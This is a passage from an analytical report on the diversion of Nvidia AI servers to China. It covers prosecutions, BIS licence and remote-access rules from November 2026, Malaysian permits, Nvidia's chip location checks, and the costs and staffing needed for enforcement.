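In a separate dispute in Houston over what prosecutors had to give the defence, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to produce private White House communications about the decision to allow some Nvidia sales to China. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that he withdrew the demand in June 2026, in an order that also delayed the trial.

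The change in policy could still help the defence. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, said the government was sending "mixed messages" about how much the controls mattered, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export-control cases at the Justice Department, suggested calling a Commerce Department licensing officer as a witness to explain that the president's comments had not changed the rules at the time.

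Excluding a single document could seriously damage a case about a chain that runs abroad, because prosecutors may have little other evidence of what happened after the servers left the United States. In the case against Lui, an alleged co-conspirator wrote in an email to a Malaysian official that all 27 servers went to China. Under the usual rule for such statements, prosecutors can use the email against Lui to prove where the servers went only if the sender wrote it during the conspiracy and to advance it. A defence lawyer could argue that telling an official the truth did nothing to advance a secret scheme. Prosecutors could answer that the sender was trying to settle the official's questions so that shipments could continue.

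Foreign freight and bank records could supply the missing evidence. US law allows prosecutors to use certified foreign business records without calling the record-keeper to testify, but a foreign company or government first has to provide them. A cooperating insider such as Sun can also describe events that American agents did not see.

Prosecutors can prove a conspiracy charge without showing that any server reached China. In the Georgia case, where nothing was delivered, the alleged messages between the defendants are the main evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that Zheng wrote in one of them, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence against us."

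## Licences, checks and tracking aimed at resale

Investigators often learn of a diversion only after the servers have left. BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia have introduced measures that act earlier or make the servers easier to find, each at a different point in the chain.

| Measure | Where it acts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller checks | Before each sale | BIS guidance since May 2025 |
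| Country licences | Exports to five countries, and later moves between or within them | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Limit on rented computing | At the data centre, after delivery | In force, with extra time for existing sites |
| Malaysian permits | When servers leave or pass through Malaysia | In force since July 2025 |
| Malaysian disclosure law | At the data centre | Draft |
| Location checks | At the chip, after delivery | Nvidia requires them of some customers; a bill is before Congress |

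### Checks before a sale

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and published guidance for companies that sell advanced chips and servers. The guidance lists red flags and suggests that sellers check when a new customer was founded, who owns it, and whether its data centre has the power, cooling and space to run what it ordered. It also suggests looking more closely at customers that bought no such chips before October 2022, when the controls began.

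Some of the buyers in the court cases would have failed these checks more clearly than others. Hao Global was old enough to look reassuring, but it had never bought a chip before October 2024. Company-1 in the Super Micro case allegedly had false leases ready for anyone who asked about its data centre. Many honest AI companies were also founded after the controls began, so a seller cannot simply refuse every new customer.

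The guidance creates no offence of its own. Its legal effect comes through the knowledge standard.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026) describes further guidance from 31 May 2026, which confirmed that a subsidiary of a Chinese-headquartered company needs a licence wherever it operates. The requirement dates from November 2023, but the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had left doubt about whether it still applied. A seller therefore has to check a Malaysian customer's parent companies as well as its address. Tracing them can take a lot of work, as Megaspeed's changes of ownership show.

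### How far down the chain a seller should look

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the supply chain was too complicated to track. The Korea Times quotes him as saying that chips reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", which is a fair description of a reseller chain.

But Nvidia can choose to check buyers it does not sell to directly. In the Georgia case, it tried to verify a Thai end user even though another company was making the sale, and its doubts helped to stop the order. Nvidia also has more influence than anyone else in the chain, because every server maker and distributor depends on its allocation of chips. It could require them to name their customers and to stop supplying any buyer it has rejected.

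After two days of closed interviews, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. According to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026), Huang told lawmakers that Tim Teter was responsible, but Teter told them he was not. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, complained that Nvidia's controls were fit for a video game company, though he also said that Teter knew the answers to the committee's questions about customers.

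Nvidia had announced changes on 30 November, the day before Huang's interview. It created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to the chief executive and the board, and began considering outside candidates. A new vice president will lead a team that assesses the security risks of products, services and customers, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia also promised to continue visiting customers after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty for customers who fail to comply.

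A compliance officer with access to the board could clear up the confusion that Meeks described and overrule a sales team that wants to release a doubtful order. The appointment would do little about a story that nobody at Nvidia recognises as false. It also would not settle how much Nvidia will tell its customers, which mattered when Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed.

There are reasons not to make sellers responsible for the whole chain. They have no power to search a warehouse or demand a stranger's bank records, and a seller that faces heavy penalties for mistakes may stop supplying an entire country. Sellers also profit from believing a customer, so a system that relies on their judgement is biased. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asking whether such companies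 could be trusted "without perpetual oversight". The November rule partly addresses this concern by moving the decision on many sales from the seller to the government.

### Licences for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A&O Shearman reports that BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

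The requirement also covers reexports to these countries and transfers within them. In the invented chain from California to Johor, the maker now needs a licence to ship to the distributor in Singapore, the distributor needs one to send the servers to Kuala Lumpur, and the reseller needs one to pass them to the trading firm. A single licence can cover several steps if the application names all the parties. A buyer that adds a tier later must get further approval from BIS.

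The new rule could have made a difference in Singapore, where Aperia allegedly resold hundreds of servers to two other companies. Each sale of a controlled server would need authorisation, even if the server never left the country. American prosecutors could then prosecute an unlicensed transfer without tracing the machine to China.

BIS will decide licence applications case by case, considering US national security and foreign policy, how well the destination country's export controls work, and how far that country helps BIS with enforcement (National Law Review, 2026). The last two criteria give Malaysia a commercial reason to tighten its rules and share customs records, since its data centres may then get their servers sooner.

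The rule has separate terms for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that advanced chips going there need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. A newly registered trading firm therefore cannot qualify for the exemption just by meeting a general description, because BIS must have approved it first.

The country licences do not cover purchases inside the United States, such as Hao Global's from Lenovo. A smuggler willing to declare AI chips as adapters would not apply for a licence to ship them to Malaysia. Buyers could also declare a country the rule does not cover. ALX Solutions allegedly shipped through Japan as well as Singapore.

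### Lying to the government instead of the seller

Supporters of licensing can argue that a dishonest buyer would have to lie to the government instead of to a seller, and would face more checks beforehand and heavier penalties afterwards. The argument about checks is stronger than the one about penalties.

An applicant must name the purchaser, the intermediate consignees, the ultimate consignee and the end user. Officials can compare these names with applications from other suppliers, export filings and intelligence reports. If a buyer gave several suppliers the same lease, BIS would have all their applications and could add up the power the servers need. It could also notice ten small orders for the same site.

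How much this helps depends on whether officials use that information. If they only read the lease and end-use statement that the sellers saw, they will tend to miss the same false claims.

Maximum penalties change much less. A wilful lie in a licence application can carry up to 20 years in prison under the Export Control Reform Act, but Lui already faces the same maximum for allegedly conspiring to violate export controls. The EAR already covered a lie that reached the government through a seller's export filing.

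The licence requirement changes the evidence prosecutors need. When Lui allegedly shipped H100 servers to Malaysia, they needed no licence unless he knew they were going on to China. Today the same shipment without a licence would be a violation wherever the servers went. If an exporter had a licence based on false information, prosecutors could show exactly what BIS had been told, but they would still have to prove who knew it was false, since an honest exporter might have repeated a trading firm's lie.

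None of this deters people whom American courts cannot reach. A director in Shenzhen or a fugitive like Chang runs little extra risk by signing a form for BIS. The licence is more useful against such people before shipment, when officials can refuse it, than afterwards.

### The exception for American companies

No licence is needed for the five countries if the ultimate consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. The exporter must report each such transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. A delivery on 1 December 2026, for example, must be reported by 4 January 2027.

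The exception spares BIS from reviewing every server that a large American cloud company sends to its own data centre in Johor, so it has more time for unfamiliar buyers. It also makes an American front company more valuable to a hidden buyer. Before November 2026, such a buyer could use almost any Malaysian company without a Chinese parent. Now a Malaysian company needs a licence, while the local branch of a Texas company may not.

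One reply is that the front would be breaking the law anyway. The EAR have long required a licence for sales "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. In the preamble to the November rule, as quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS interprets those words to include cases where the Chinese company was "the purchaser in the transaction (directly or indirectly)". So if a company in Shenzhen secretly pays an American straw buyer, the sale needs a licence despite the exception.

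That closes the legal gap, but an honest supplier still has to find out what the buyer is hiding. The reporting duty helps expose only some front companies. Each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These details could reveal that a Delaware company belongs to a group in Beijing, but ownership alone would not expose Hao Global, because its owner lived in Texas and its Chinese customers supplied money instead of holding shares.

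The quantities might have exposed the scheme, since an analyst who saw hundreds of servers going to a company with an empty office in Sugar Land would have had good reason to ask about its data centre. BIS also receives reports from different suppliers, so it can add up orders that one front company has split among them.

The report has two weaknesses. It arrives after the transaction, when the servers may already be in Hong Kong. According to The National Law Review's list of its contents, it also identifies products by model rather than serial number, so BIS cannot use it alone to match a server found in Shanghai to a particular sale.

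Lawyers describe the exception as covering an ultimate consignee "or" an end user with American headquarters. On a literal reading, an American reseller that takes delivery in Johor might qualify even if its customer is Malaysian. But the report would have to name that customer as an additional end user, and the resale in Johor would be an in-country transfer that needs its own licence.

The exception probably makes American fronts more attractive by letting them avoid the licence review, but it exposes their organisers to a greater risk of prosecution than a Malaysian front would. Federal agents can search an American front's office, obtain its bank records and arrest its owner, as happened to Hsu.

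### The limit on rented computing

A Chinese company that can rent servers in Malaysia has less need to smuggle them. Before the November rule, it could generally rent as many as it wanted. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

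With an H100's TPP rounded to 16,000, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

That is about 94 eight-chip servers, which would draw just under one megawatt at full load. Newer, faster chips use up the allowance sooner.

The limit applies to a single site or to "linked data centers", which are separate sites connected to operate as one pool, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's servers over three connected buildings. It is less clear what happens if a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. No single operator would exceed the limit, and each might be unaware of the other rentals. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment to BIS on the threshold and on how capacity is added up. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

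The control still applies after delivery. If a data centre in Johor buys servers for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs authorisation for the change. Data centres that were already above the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions". The control excludes computing used only by commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users, if someone files a report with BIS.

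Suppliers must obtain information about the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether people or companies in China directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. Legal commentators disagree about what happens if the data centre refuses to answer. The National Law Review calls the refusal a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping, while Holland & Knight says that under the rule the supplier is presumed to know of the forbidden use.

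BIS also says in the preamble that the older control "has never been limited only to" end users and consignees. In BIS's view, it also covers a Chinese company that takes more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. If a supplier had known that Speedmatrix would rent most of its servers to Alibaba, BIS could therefore argue that the sale needed a licence even before November 2026. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

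Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of earlier deployments contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient. A company challenging the rule could cite both facts. Such a challenge would threaten the rental limit more than the country licences, which are conventional controls on the movement of goods. Nvidia says it supports legislation that would give the remote-access rules a stronger legal basis.

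The limit could also increase smuggling. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), written before the rule, calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips. If BIS blocks remote access for large customers, some may give up or use Chinese chips, but others may pay more for servers in the grey market. Nobody can yet measure this effect.

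### Malaysian permits and disclosure

Malaysia's permit requirement for advanced American AI chips applies when a server leaves the declared country, the step that US export filings do not cover. It is based on the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which requires a company to give at least 30 days' notice before it exports, tranships or transits an unlisted item that it knows or reasonably suspects will be misused.

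A freight company in Port Klang now has a reason to ask for a permit before it accepts a trading firm's servers for shipment to Hong Kong. An honest carrier will refuse them if the firm has no permit. The permit requirement is less effective against a firm that misdescribes the goods.

Malaysia's draft disclosure law would require data centres to file reports, which could reveal sites that import many chips but use little electricity. But a company that diverts servers before they reach a data centre might never have to file, so officials would need to compare the reports with import records.

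Malaysia also wants information from suppliers. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips. In a recent case described in the same article, Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell hardware at a data centre in Shanghai reportedly linked to Alice Huang. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the machines to a customer in Malaysia, but did not name the customer. Its records show the first destination, but not who moved the servers or whether they left before Malaysia introduced permits.

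### Checking where a chip is

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lets data-centre operators monitor their chips. Nvidia will now require foreign neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use it so that they can "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Installing the software was optional when Nvidia first described it. Earlier still, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, the company had not formally confirmed that it could locate a chip.

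The check measures how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, TechRound reports. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

If a chip declared to be in Johor exchanges a signal with a computer in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of that computer. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds, so a fast reply can rule out China. Congested networks and indirect cables also cause delays, so a slow reply proves little. This timing test works best when there is a trusted computer close to the declared site.

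A dummy server can carry a sticker, but it cannot produce a chip's reply to a location check if the reply must include a digital signature that only the real chip can create. A location check would also have been more useful than a visit for the boxed equipment at Megaspeed, but only after somebody had installed it.

An owner who has sent servers to China can disconnect them from Nvidia's system. The disconnection would be suspicious, but someone would have to notice it and follow up. Limited coverage is currently a bigger problem. Nvidia says the system covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. A requirement aimed at neoclouds may also miss a trading firm that poses as an ordinary business.

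The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. This reporting duty could stop sellers from keeping their suspicions about a customer to themselves.

Congress had not passed the bill by the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. The bill had support from both parties, and The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* suggests that Republican leaders had reason to put export restrictions into the annual defence bill before Democrats took control of Congress in January. A similar attempt the year before had failed. Senator Warren told the hearing that Huang had lobbied hard against those provisions.

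Nvidia's main technical objection has been to hidden controls. In August 2025 it said that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers could find and use them. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), the bill would not require a kill switch, though some policy experts also objected to location checks. Nvidia's decision to require its own software weakens the argument that location checks are unsafe in principle. Nvidia can still object to a design that Congress or BIS imposes, especially one built into the hardware, where a flaw would be hard to fix.

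### Cost, delay and lost sales

Licences and customer checks delay honest companies and cost them money. Suppose a distributor has borrowed at 8% a year to buy 50 servers at $266,330 each, the price on the Thai purchase order in the Georgia case. A three-month wait for a licence costs it about $266,000 in interest, the price of one server. The customer also loses three months of use from machines that newer models will soon outperform.

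Holland & Knight expects a significant burden on companies throughout the supply chain. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) called the Biden administration's rule complex and partly impractical. Those comments do not apply directly to the November rule, which requires licences for far fewer destinations. But the November rule's checks on data-centre customers are new, and a small operator may struggle to find out who ultimately controls each company that rents a few servers.

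Nvidia's partners may already be losing sales. The company reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as the controls tightened. If so, honest data centre operators are waiting along with any dishonest ones. A temporary halt while companies prepare licence applications would do modest harm, but a long one could push operators towards other suppliers.

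Huang argues more broadly that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips. This is a serious objection to limits on lawful sales, but it has less force against measures aimed at resale, because a seller that obeys the law was never entitled to revenue from smuggled servers. For Malaysia and its neighbours, the relevant loss is the business of honest customers who find a licence too slow or uncertain. Fast approvals for well-documented data centres would reduce this loss.

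### Who will do the checking

Faster approvals and closer scrutiny both need staff. Grunewald and Fist pointed out in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Four of the five newly controlled countries are in that region.

A thorough inspection of one warehouse could take an officer a full day. In the earlier example of a warehouse where one server in ten is a dummy, testing the sample of 29 servers would take more than seven hours at 15 minutes each. Company-1 allegedly used three warehouses for the August 2025 audit. BIS can borrow staff from embassies or work with local officers, as it did at Megaspeed, but those officers also have other duties.

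Monthly reports and licence applications could help BIS choose which sites to visit, if analysts have time to read them. Staffing may not be the only constraint if the disputed claims that the Commerce Department cut back its smuggling investigations are true. BIS must also issue the licences and enforce the limits in the November rule, which, according to WilmerHale, it described as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The firm takes that description as a sign of disagreement within the government.
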